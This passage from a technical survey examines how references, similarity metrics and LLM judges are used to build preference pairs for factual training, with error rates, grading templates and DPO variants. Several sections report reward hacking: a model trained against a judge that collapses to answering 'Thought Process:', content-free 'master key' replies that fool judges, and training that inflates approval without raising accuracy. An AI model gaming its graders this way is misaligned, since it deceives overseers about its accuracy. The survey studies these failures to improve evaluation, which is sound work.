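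Both papers report their main results as ROUGE scores, which can rise while a summary still gives the wrong date. Later researchers kept the training method but ranked outputs differently. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a successor to SLiC in which human preferences can replace similarity to the reference. *SCURank* (2026) replaces ROUGE in BRIO with a score for how many important pieces of information a summary contains.

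### Similarity as a reward

RefAlign and BLEUBERI, two methods from 2025, use similarity to a reference answer as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. As in BRIO, the reference answer is used to rank the model's answers but is not a chosen answer.

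*Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes RefAlign, which samples two answers per question and rewards BERTScore recall against a reference answer, with a small correction for length. The reference answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the ones being trained. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, RefAlign raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate from 14.7% to 34.9%, while SFT on the same kind of reference answers raised it to only 20.9%. A variant closer to DPO used BERTScore to label the sampled answers as chosen or rejected, and its win rate reached 40.7%.

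Those win rates measure what GPT-4 prefers. The trained model's answers were also more than 50% longer than before, at 2,379 characters against 1,518. A recall score would be expected to encourage longer answers, since each extra word is another chance to match the reference. With a correction for length, the RefAlign win rate was 31.5%, well above the 21.0% for SFT.

A separate experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring factual accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained four models to state how confident they were in their answers, with BERTScore as part of the reward, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with reference answers. Llama-2-7B went from 23.9% to 35.4% correct on TruthfulQA and from 43.4% to 47.8% on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, and in all eight it was higher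 than with an earlier method that used a trained reward model. But the training also included SFT on another dataset and a reward for well-judged confidence, so the gain over the original models doesn't show the effect of the similarity reward alone.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, first checked how often BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per question, users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. Always picking the longer answer matched the user's choice in 65.1% of cases, and two trained reward models did only slightly better than BLEU.

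They then used BLEU as the reward, sampling eight answers per question. They trained on the 5,000 of 50,000 questions where the original model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, after a first round of SFT) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
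| SFT on the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Trained reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

These are again preference scores. Chang and colleagues also checked the 7B Qwen model's factual claims with VeriScore, which extracts the claims in a long answer and checks whether evidence supports them. The model trained on BLEU scored higher than the SFT and reward-model versions on two of three question sets and matched the reward-model version on the third. As they point out, VeriScore doesn't establish whether an answer is correct for the question. For example, a response could score well by making well-supported claims about the Apollo programme without giving the date the question asked for.

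Token overlap did less well in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), which compares ROUGE-L and BERTScore with two learned scorers as rewards for small Qwen models. A judge rated the models trained with the learned scorers substantially higher than those trained on token overlap. BLEU's success in BLEUBERI may therefore depend on the questions and references used there, since most of the data concerned writing tasks.

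*Faithful Activation Verbalization* is the most direct test of using BERTScore to make preference pairs. A model reconstructs a short text from a language model's internal activations, and a judge checks whether someone could answer questions about the original from the reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues sampled eight reconstructions per text, paired the best with the worst according to one score, and trained with DPO. Pairing by BERTScore changed the result for questions about details from 0.335 to 0.332. Pairing by the judge's grade on such questions raised it to 0.405, even though the reconstructions became less similar to the original, with BERTScore falling from 0.424 to 0.364.

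This is strong evidence that a model can recover more facts while its similarity score drops, but weaker evidence that BERTScore misleads training, because the pairs selected with BERTScore didn't raise even BERTScore, which stayed at 0.42. The judge that made the better pairs also graded the outcome. The facts in this task are in the activations, so the model doesn't have to remember them.

### Two imperfect metrics that must agree

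If two metrics make different errors, their results should be more reliable when they agree. Ye and colleagues based their 2026 method for summaries on this idea. They used an embedding metric, SBERTScore, and an entailment metric, SummaC, to compare each summary with the source document, so they needed no reference summary. For every document, a model wrote two nearly identical summaries, for example the two most probable ones from its search. The researchers kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher for consistency, which removed between 27% and 37% of pairs, and then trained with DPO.

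They graded the results with AlignScore, a different factual-consistency metric. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, BART's score rose from 61.9 after SFT to 86.6. The three larger models gained less: GPT-J went from 59.7 to 75.8, Llama-3.2-3B from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 82.5 to 83.2. All four also improved on summaries of Reddit posts. On those posts, training on human preferences lowered the AlignScore of all three models that the researchers could test it on, and BART's fell from 84.9 to 73.1.

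For BART on XSum with near-identical pairs, the embedding metric alone gave 71.4 and the entailment metric alone gave 79.7. Using both gave 78.5 without the agreement rule and 86.6 with it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agreement rule helps, and it usually does in their data, but it slightly lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J on the Reddit posts.

Similar wording within each pair also mattered. When BART's second summary was a random sample that shared little wording with the first, the final score was 72.0 instead of 86.6. The researchers' explanation is that two nearly identical summaries differ in little except the facts, so the model can't learn much else from them. A reference answer and a model's own answer usually differ in far more than the facts.

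AlignScore and SummaC are both entailment metrics, so the evaluation isn't fully independent of the training. ChatGPT also found more summaries without errors after training. But when it judged overall quality, it preferred the trained summaries to the SFT summaries less than half the time in seven of eight settings, mainly because the trained summaries left out details. Some of the gain may therefore come from including less detail. ROUGE-L also fell, from 36.4 to 33.9 for BART on XSum, so the training would look harmful if judged only by overlap with the reference summaries.

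### When word overlap is good enough

Word overlap works when the correct answer is short and unique. If the question asks for a year or a surname, a program can check for that string and accept a few known variants. In a test on medical notes, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses a rule to check the patient's name, age and sex, allowing a two-year error in the age. It uses a judge to grade the main complaint because doctors can phrase it in many ways.

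The word that makes an answer right or wrong affects the score less when the answer is long. Changing 1969 to 1968 lowers token F1 by 0.125 when both texts have eight words, but by only 0.01 when they have a hundred. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU scores matched people's judgments less closely the more the reference and the answers differed in length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

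Even an entailment check can reject a correct answer when a question has several valid ones. If someone asks for a moon of Jupiter and the reference is "Europa", the correct answer "Io" shares no word with it and doesn't follow from it. Adding references helps if they cover the valid answers.

An incomplete reference has a similar effect. Suppose the question is who won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the reference names only Marie Curie. The answer "Henri Becquerel, Pierre Curie and Marie Curie" is correct and complete, but its token F1 is 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, it would count as wrong, and the model would be trained to prefer the incomplete reference.

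If the reference is wrong, a more accurate similarity score rewards the mistake more reliably. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work that found hallucinations in reference summaries written by people. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, BLEU's agreement with users fell to 60.9% when the only reference came from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Always picking the longer answer did better. A judge can handle paraphrase and length better than these measures. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges become substantially more accurate when they can see a reference from a stronger model, but this gain also depends on the quality of the reference.

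## A second model as judge of agreement with the reference

A judge compares the meanings of two answers rather than their wording, so most current language models would accept "It was 1969" and reject only the Apollo answer that gives 1968. But judging each answer takes another model call, and the judge also makes errors.

### The SimpleQA grading template

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, together with a grading prompt that later papers reuse or adapt. A program fills three slots in the prompt with the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The prompt also contains examples of each grade and rules for borderline cases, and it asks the judge to return a single letter:

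- A (correct): the answer contains the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it.
- B (incorrect): some statement in the answer contradicts the reference, even if the model hedges it.
- C (not attempted): the answer doesn't fully give the reference, but nothing in it contradicts the reference either.

The program then uses the grade to build preference pairs. It drops answers graded A and stores answers graded B as rejected, with the reference answer as chosen. The researcher has to decide what to do with answers graded C, such as "I don't know." If these are stored as rejected, training teaches the model to give an answer even when it lacks the knowledge.

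One example in the prompt asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" gets a B. A reply that one of the two is Malia and that the other name is uncertain gets a C, but "Malia" alone gets a B, presumably because it implies that there is only one child. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, 115k passes because it rounds to 120k, and 113k fails. Another example, meant to show that the unit can be missing, breaks this rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 m.

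Small changes in the wording of the grading prompt can change the grade. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists incomplete answers under "incorrect", so the reply that names only Malia and admits doubt about the other child would probably move from C to B. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference. Taken literally, that rule accepts "Malia, Sasha, and Susan". Other judges return a number, such as the score from 0 to 1 in Yamamoto and Kawahara's *Style-Debiased DPO*.

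### What the judge has in view

A judge that sees the reference answer checks agreement with the reference, which is the same as truth only if the reference is true and complete. Researchers can instead show the judge the document the reference came from, or only the question and the model's answer. The table compares the three set-ups on the question "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?", assuming the judge follows its instructions.

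| Model's answer | Judge sees the reference | Judge sees a source document | Judge sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1968", with a correct reference | Catches the error | Catches it if the document gives the date | Catches it if the judge knows the date |
| "1969, after a launch from Texas" (it was Florida) | Has nothing to check the launch site against | Catches it if the document covers the launch | Catches it if the judge knows the launch site |
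| "1969", but the reference wrongly gives 1968 | Rejects a true answer | Accepts it | Accepts it if the judge knows the date |
| "1969", but reference and document both give 1968 | Rejects a true answer | Rejects a true answer | Accepts it if the judge knows the date |

The invented claim about Fujii Kaze's songs shows that the errors a judge can catch depend heavily on what the reference contains. A judge with only the reference answer could object to the claim that "Matsuri" was number one for six weeks, because the reference ranks that song third. If the model had made the same claim about the song in first place, the reference would not have contradicted it, and only a judge with the article could have seen that the claim had no support. But a true statement that the article doesn't mention would also look unsupported to that judge.

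### Agreement with people

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with their judge, a ChatGPT model, on two, though they note that this was not a formal study. Another check in the same paper was less favorable to the judge. A person answered 1,000 of the benchmark's questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues examined all 56 and found that the judge had wrongly rejected 15. In another 13, the person had answered incompletely or misread a source. The remaining 28 were due to a fault in the question or its reference answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers.

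Fewer than a quarter of the answers marked incorrect were therefore the person's own mistakes. The share is this low because the person made few mistakes, so most of the total came from the judge's errors and faulty questions. If a model were often wrong, many more of its rejected answers would be real mistakes.

Model answers are also longer than people's, which makes them harder to grade. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, graded each of a set of model answers ten times with the original prompt, at a temperature high enough to make the grades vary, and then read the answers with the least consistent grades. Some were correct but added information or corrected an assumption in the question. Others hedged or claimed the information was hard to find. Approximate numbers also led to inconsistent grades. One question asks how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump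 Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference is 200 and the model answered 180, which is right if 200 has one significant figure and wrong if it has three.

Haas and colleagues replaced the rounding rule with an explicit range for each numerical question. When they added these ranges to the reference answers, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

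*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between model judges and human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Five of the researchers graded 500 model answers by majority vote, using the reference answers and, where necessary, a search engine. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.90, Qwen2.5-72B 0.88 and Llama-3-8B 0.73. Three fifths of the questions were mathematical, so these figures may not apply to factual questions.

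They also don't measure what judges do when the reference is wrong, because the people graded the answers against the same references. The prompt for Omni-Judge, one of the specialized judges in that study, states that the reference is always correct. A judge that follows this instruction will reject every true answer that contradicts a false reference. A person following the same instruction would also reject those answers, so the two would agree perfectly on them.

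Faulty references are probably more common among preference pairs than in the original set of questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. Their figure is probably higher because they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong when the reference is false. Preference training selects questions in a similar way, since a pair arises only when the model and the reference disagree.

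### Answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues began their study after a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B as a judge that was given the reference answer and rewarded every answer it accepted. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model produced only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge accepted about 90% of its answers.

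The researchers then tested ten such responses on other judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets, three on mathematics and two on a broader range of subjects, so every acceptance was an error. The general-purpose judges were given the question and the reference answer, and instructed to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

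The paper's summary figure shows a false positive rate (the share of these responses that a judge accepts) of up to 80%, which is about Llama-3-70B's average across all ten responses and five test sets. That model's highest single rate was 95.1%, for a blank space on competition mathematics. The table also gives results for Multi-subject RLVR, the test set with the most factual questions.

| Judge | Kappa with people | False positives, Multi-subject RLVR | False positives, all five sets | Worst single result |
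|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 10.4% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o1 | – | 0.9% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 0.7% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 66.2% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 51.4% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 9.0% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's agreement with people poorly predicted how often it made these errors. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. The 500 answers in the agreement test came from a model that was trying to solve the problems, so they would have included few or no bare colons.

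Larger judges didn't always give fewer false positives either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined high agreement with few false positives, but the false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the answer they should be grading. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, the other broad set, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question also has a drawback, because a judge often needs it to interpret a short factual answer. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from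 12.6% to 40.4%.

Zhao and colleagues proposed fixing the judge by training it on bad examples. They took 160,000 existing graded answers and added 20,000 new ones, each only the opening sentence of a solution and labeled as wrong. They used SFT on this mixture to turn Qwen2.5-7B into Master-RM-7B, which almost never accepted the ten test responses, although none of them had appeared in its training data. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it hadn't just learned to reject more answers.

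But most of the improvement came from the older data. Other researchers had trained a judge, Multi-sub RM, from the same model on the 160,000 answers alone, and its overall rate was already 1.1%. The new examples mainly removed the worst remaining failures. The test also covers only responses without content, so it doesn't show that Master-RM is better at catching a well-written answer with a false date.

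### Judging without a reference

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) is about well-written false answers. In each round of training, Qwen3-4B sampled four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference. Zhou paired answers the model accepted with ones it rejected, then used DPO to train it to prefer the accepted answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. A program compared the model's final answers with the correct ones, but Zhou did not use the results in training.

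On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge approved 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. This is less surprising given that, before training, it approved nearly 72% of answers when only 21% were correct, so at least 70% of the answers it approved were wrong. If the training questions were similar, most of the chosen answers were wrong too.

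Zhou then repeated the training with the same data and algorithm, but replaced the judge's verdict with exact match to the correct answer. The gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO. This control is the study's closest approximation to training with a reliable reference.

Other judges also accepted more of the same model's wrong answers. The false positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 with Llama-3.1-8B as judge and from 0.76 to 0.92 with Gemma-3-12B. The newly accepted errors were well presented and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

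In a test on 128 questions, the judge's false positive rate was still 0.719 when it was told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the model's answer. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. This answer in effect serves as the reference. If the judge produces it independently, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake, so the false positive rate can't exceed the judge's error rate on the questions the model got wrong, about 0.07 here. Zhou attributes the improvement to having the judge commit to an answer first. But the rule for accepting answers also changed, from letting the judge choose a score to requiring the two answers to match, so both changes may have helped.

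The remedy may not work as well for facts. The judge was free to reason and the answering model was not, so the judge could solve problems that the answering model got wrong. Reasoning can help a model work out a sum, but usually not a date it never stored. If the same model answers and judges, it may well commit to the same wrong date twice. In a programming test, committing to its own solution first worsened the results of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

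The inflation also depends on the setting. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most one minus the accuracy, so the inflation must be small when the model is usually right. Zhou found no inflation on TruthfulQA, where 89% of the model's answers were already truthful. When Gemma-3-12B was the model being trained, inflation appeared in three of five runs.

### How judge errors affect a pair

When the chosen answer is always the reference, a judge does more harm by rejecting a correct answer than by accepting a wrong one. If it rejects a correct answer, that answer becomes the rejected side of a pair, and DPO lowers its probability relative to the reference answer. If it accepts a wrong answer, no pair is formed, so the question goes unused and training does not directly correct the error.

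Their frequency depends on the model as well as the judge. Let $a$ be the share of the model's answers that are true, $r$ the share of true answers that the judge rejects, and $s$ the share of false answers that it accepts. The share of pairs whose rejected answer is actually true is then

$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)(1-s)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 questions and a hypothetical judge that rejects 5% of true answers and accepts 10% of false ones.

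| Model's accuracy | True answers rejected | False answers rejected | False answers that escape | Share of pairs with a true rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 540 | 60 | 3.6% |
| 70% | 35 | 270 | 30 | 11.5% |
| 90% | 45 | 90 | 10 | 33.3% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but the pairs get worse as the model improves. A judge that is reliable enough for the first round of training may therefore not be reliable enough for a later one.

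Since false rejections do more harm here, it makes sense to reject an answer only when the evidence is strong, for instance when several verdicts agree, although this leaves more errors undetected. In Zhou's set-up, avoiding false acceptances matters more, because accepted answers become the chosen ones and accepting a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

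If researchers build the pairs only once, the judge grades answers that the model wrote before any training on the verdicts, so they resemble the ordinary answers used to measure the judge's agreement with people. The judge may accept any answer that is just a colon, but this hardly matters if the model never writes one. The model can still learn a pattern in the judge's mistakes, such as rejecting true answers that run long, but further training on the same pairs gives it no new verdicts to exploit.

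In repeated training, the judge grades answers from a model that its earlier verdicts have already changed. An answer that once appeared in one sample out of thousands can then become the model's most common answer, as "Thought Process:" did. This happens easily in reinforcement learning because it rewards every answer the judge accepts.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, warn of the same problem with factual questions. They trained a model on 10,000 such questions, with GPT-4o as judge using the SimpleQA template, and rewarded only answers graded A. They say that weaker judges may accept answers that are excessively long but incorrect, and that the model in training can learn to exploit this. They report no measurements of this effect. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the wrong answers that the judge accepted got shorter.

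Training that always uses the reference as the chosen answer is less exposed to the judge's mistakes, since the loss never directly rewards an error that the judge accepts. But if researchers rebuild the pairs each round, training repeatedly lowers the probability of only the errors that the judge catches, and some of that probability can move to errors it misses. Over several rounds, the judge should miss a growing share of the remaining errors, and its approval rate would then overstate the model's accuracy. This follows from how the pairs are built, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhou tested it. PASTA avoids the problem because it uses no judge to select its pairs.

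An evaluation with the same judge would miss this kind of exploitation. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the SimpleQA test, where accuracy rose from 18.9% to 28.3%. Accuracy rose less, from 16.1% to 18.6%, on AA-Omniscience, another factual benchmark, which Gemini 2.5 Flash graded. The two benchmarks differ in more than the judge, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the model had exploited GPT-4o.

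Using a different judge for the evaluation may not be enough. In one of Zhou's experiments, an answer was approved only if judges from three model families all accepted it. Training against this panel also raised the false positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, from 0.56 to 0.85. The exact-match check did reveal the problem, and a similar check is often possible for short factual answers. For longer answers, people need to read at least a sample.

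## How wrong a rejected answer should be

Ordinary DPO treats a rejected answer that dates the Moon landing to 1968 the same as one that denies the landing happened. Researchers have several ways to make training depend on how wrong a rejected answer is. A rejected answer used this way is called a graded negative.

### Cut-offs, weights, margins and rankings

The simplest way to select rejected answers is to set a cut-off for how wrong they must be. Let $d$ be an answer's wrongness, equal to one minus its similarity score, and suppose a judge's scores give $d = 0.2$ for the 1968 answer and $d = 0.9$ for the denial. With a cut-off at 0.5, only the denial produces a preference pair, so training never corrects the date. This method also treats every answer past the cut-off the same.

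If the model has given several wrong answers to one question, researchers can also choose which to reject. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) orders the candidates from easiest to hardest: a random answer to an unrelated question, an answer to a related question, a wrong answer sampled at high temperature, and a wrong answer sampled at low temperature. Hardness depends on how likely the model is to give the answer, which may have little to do with how far the answer is from the truth. A model can be confident in a small error, such as dating the Moon landing to 1968, or in a large one, such as claiming it never happened.

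A third option is to weight each pair's loss by its wrongness:

$$L = -d\,\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

A fourth is to require a larger margin for a worse answer:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta m - \kappa d)$$

where the constant $\kappa$ sets how much wrongness counts. The F-DPO method for reducing hallucinations includes a margin of this kind.

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\kappa$ at 2, the weighted loss starts at 0.139 for the 1968 answer and 0.624 for the denial. The margin version starts at 0.913 and 1.953. A pair's effect on training depends on its push, the number that multiplies the difference between the two answers' gradients. The table shows the push at the start and after the margin has reached 20.

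| | 1968, start | Denial, start | 1968, margin 20 | Denial, margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Weighted loss | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Required margin | 0.060 | 0.086 | 0.017 | 0.045 |

The weight makes the denial's push 4.5 times as large as the 1968 answer's at any margin. With a required margin, the two pushes start closer in size, but the denial's lasts longer. It falls to 0.050, the starting value for an ordinary pair, when the margin reaches 18, while the 1968 answer's push falls to that value at a margin of 4. As in ordinary DPO, both losses keep falling however large the margin gets. Researchers who think near misses are more useful can reverse either formula by replacing $d$ with $1-d$.

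A ranking uses several answers at once. Putting the reference first, 1968 second and the denial third gives three pairs. In one of them, 1968 is the chosen answer, so training raises a false answer relative to a worse one. BRIO, a 2022 summarization method, required a larger gap between summaries that were further apart in its ranking.

### A strength for each pair in SP2DPO

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, give every pair its own $\beta$, which judges set before training. Each judge sees the question and both answers. It names the main difference between them (safety, factuality, instructions, reasoning, helpfulness or style), then rates the size of that difference and its own confidence that the preference is justified, both from 0 to 1. The strength is

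$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

so it ranges from 0.03 to 0.3. The named difference doesn't enter the formula, which means a factual error gets a high $\beta$ only if the judge also rates it as large and is confident about it. In the default version, three judges each use three prompts. The method takes the median over prompts and then averages over judges.

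If the judges rate the size of the two Apollo errors at 0.2 and 0.9 with full confidence, $\beta$ is 0.084 for the 1968 error and 0.273 for the denial, and their pushes start at 0.042 and 0.137. He et al. prove that fixed loss weights can't reproduce this scheme, because $\beta$ also determines how quickly the push fades. They describe a larger $\beta$ as a stronger update, which is true only while margins are small. Here, the 1968 error gets the larger push once the margin passes about 8, and at a margin of 20 its push is 0.013, compared with 0.001 for the denial. This fits the derivation of DPO, in which a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. Pairs the judges doubted also keep a small push for a long time, since their $\beta$ never falls below 0.03.

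He and colleagues trained four models on 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by language models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| Random $\beta$ per pair | 6.02 | 39.35 | – | 32.02 |
| DPO, best of three $\beta$ values | 7.45 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.80 |
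| SP2DPO, default | 6.82 | 41.02 | – | 34.19 |
| SP2DPO, best version | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

The best version of SP2DPO beat DPO on two models and lost on two. But He and colleagues picked that version by its score on the same benchmark, and they had at least nine combinations of judge and prompt to choose from, compared with only three settings for DPO. The default version scored slightly below DPO on all three models that had a result. It beat random strengths on all three by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the judges' ratings carried some useful information. The experiment didn't test factual accuracy, which He and colleagues list as a limitation.

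### Training on wrong answers only

If degrees of wrongness are informative, a model should be able to learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested this on four tasks, each with its own measure of how close a wrong answer comes to being right:

- Knowledge Crosswords asks the model to fill three blanks so that the result satisfies a set of facts. The measure is the share of blanks filled correctly.
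- NLGraph asks for the shortest path through a network. The measure compares the length of the model's path with the shortest and longest possible ones, so if the right length is 5, a path of 8 is less wrong than one of 11.
- In Bio Generation, the model writes a biography, and the measure is the share of its individual claims that Wikipedia passages support. Yao and colleagues count a biography as correct if that share exceeds 90%.
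- COM2 has multiple-choice questions about common sense. A separate model, Vera, scores how plausible each option is.

Yao and colleagues had Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each write ten answers per question, removed the correct ones, and tried several ways to decide which of two wrong answers was better. Accuracy averaged 0.553 over most combinations of method and model, where guessing gives 0.5. Preferring the longer answer did worse than guessing, at 0.474. The best method, at 0.709, had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps. GPT-4o was noticeably worse at judging its own answers than those of the other two models.

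Judges were least accurate when two answers were close in quality. In a test on Knowledge Crosswords that also included fully correct answers, their average accuracy was 0.696 when the two answers differed by three correct blanks, 0.636 when they differed by two and 0.518 when they differed by one. A weight or required margin based on small differences in a judge's scores would therefore be very noisy.

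The researchers then trained Llama3-8B with DPO, using 4,000 pairs of wrong answers per run and labeling the less wrong answer in each pair as chosen. On average over the four tasks, the remaining wrong answers were up to 9.0 percentage points closer to correct, accuracy rose by up to 7.0 points, and calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) fell by up to 9.4 points. These maximums came from three different ways of making the pairs. Averaged over all the ways tested, the improvements were 7.4, 4.5 and 4.4 points, respectively.

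The 7.0-point gain in accuracy came almost entirely from two tasks. Accuracy rose from 14.2% to 30.3% on shortest paths and from 2.7% to 12.9% on biographies, but by only 1.0 point on Knowledge Crosswords and 0.8 points on COM2. The test sets were small, with about 38 questions for shortest paths and about 63 for each of the others, so one shortest-path question changes accuracy by 2.6 points. Yao and colleagues trained only Llama3-8B and used one random seed throughout.

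Across the training runs, the accuracy of the preference labels was almost uncorrelated with the gain in task accuracy (correlation 0.002). Even pairs ordered by the wrongness measure gave no larger gain than the best pairs from GPT-4o. This counts against the idea that the model learned degrees of wrongness. It may have learned something else that the chosen answers shared, such as a clearer layout, and training on randomly ordered pairs would help test that.

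Correct answers are still much better when they are available. On Knowledge Crosswords, pairing the model's correct answers with its wrong ones raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, while the best result with wrong answers only was 62.7%. The shortest-path task was an exception, where wrong-only pairs from the model's own answers reached 29.2% and pairs with correct answers reached 15.3%. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, training on wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly, from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5%. The researchers had no measure of which wrong MedMCQA option was closer to the truth, and there is usually no such measure for names either.

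### Likelihood displacement

Training against a near miss may also lower the probability of the reference answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trace this effect, called likelihood displacement, to how a model represents its answers.

At each position, the model turns the question and the answer so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its inner product with the hidden embedding is the token's score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. When both answers in a pair are single tokens, a training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

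As an invented example, suppose the chosen token "No" has the vector (-2, 0), the rejected token "Never" has (-3, 1), and "Yes" has (2, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, -1). A step equal to that difference changes the score of "No" by -2, of "Never" by -4 and of "Yes" by +2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. If "No" started at 90% and the other two at 5% each, a small step in this direction would slightly lower the probability of "No" and sharply raise that of "Yes".

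Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They trained each one to say in a single token whether it agreed with a statement, first with SFT and then with DPO on just one statement. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
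| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

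For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h(y^+_{<k}),\; \sum_{k'} h(y^-_{<k'}) \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h(y^+_{<k}) \Big\|^2$$

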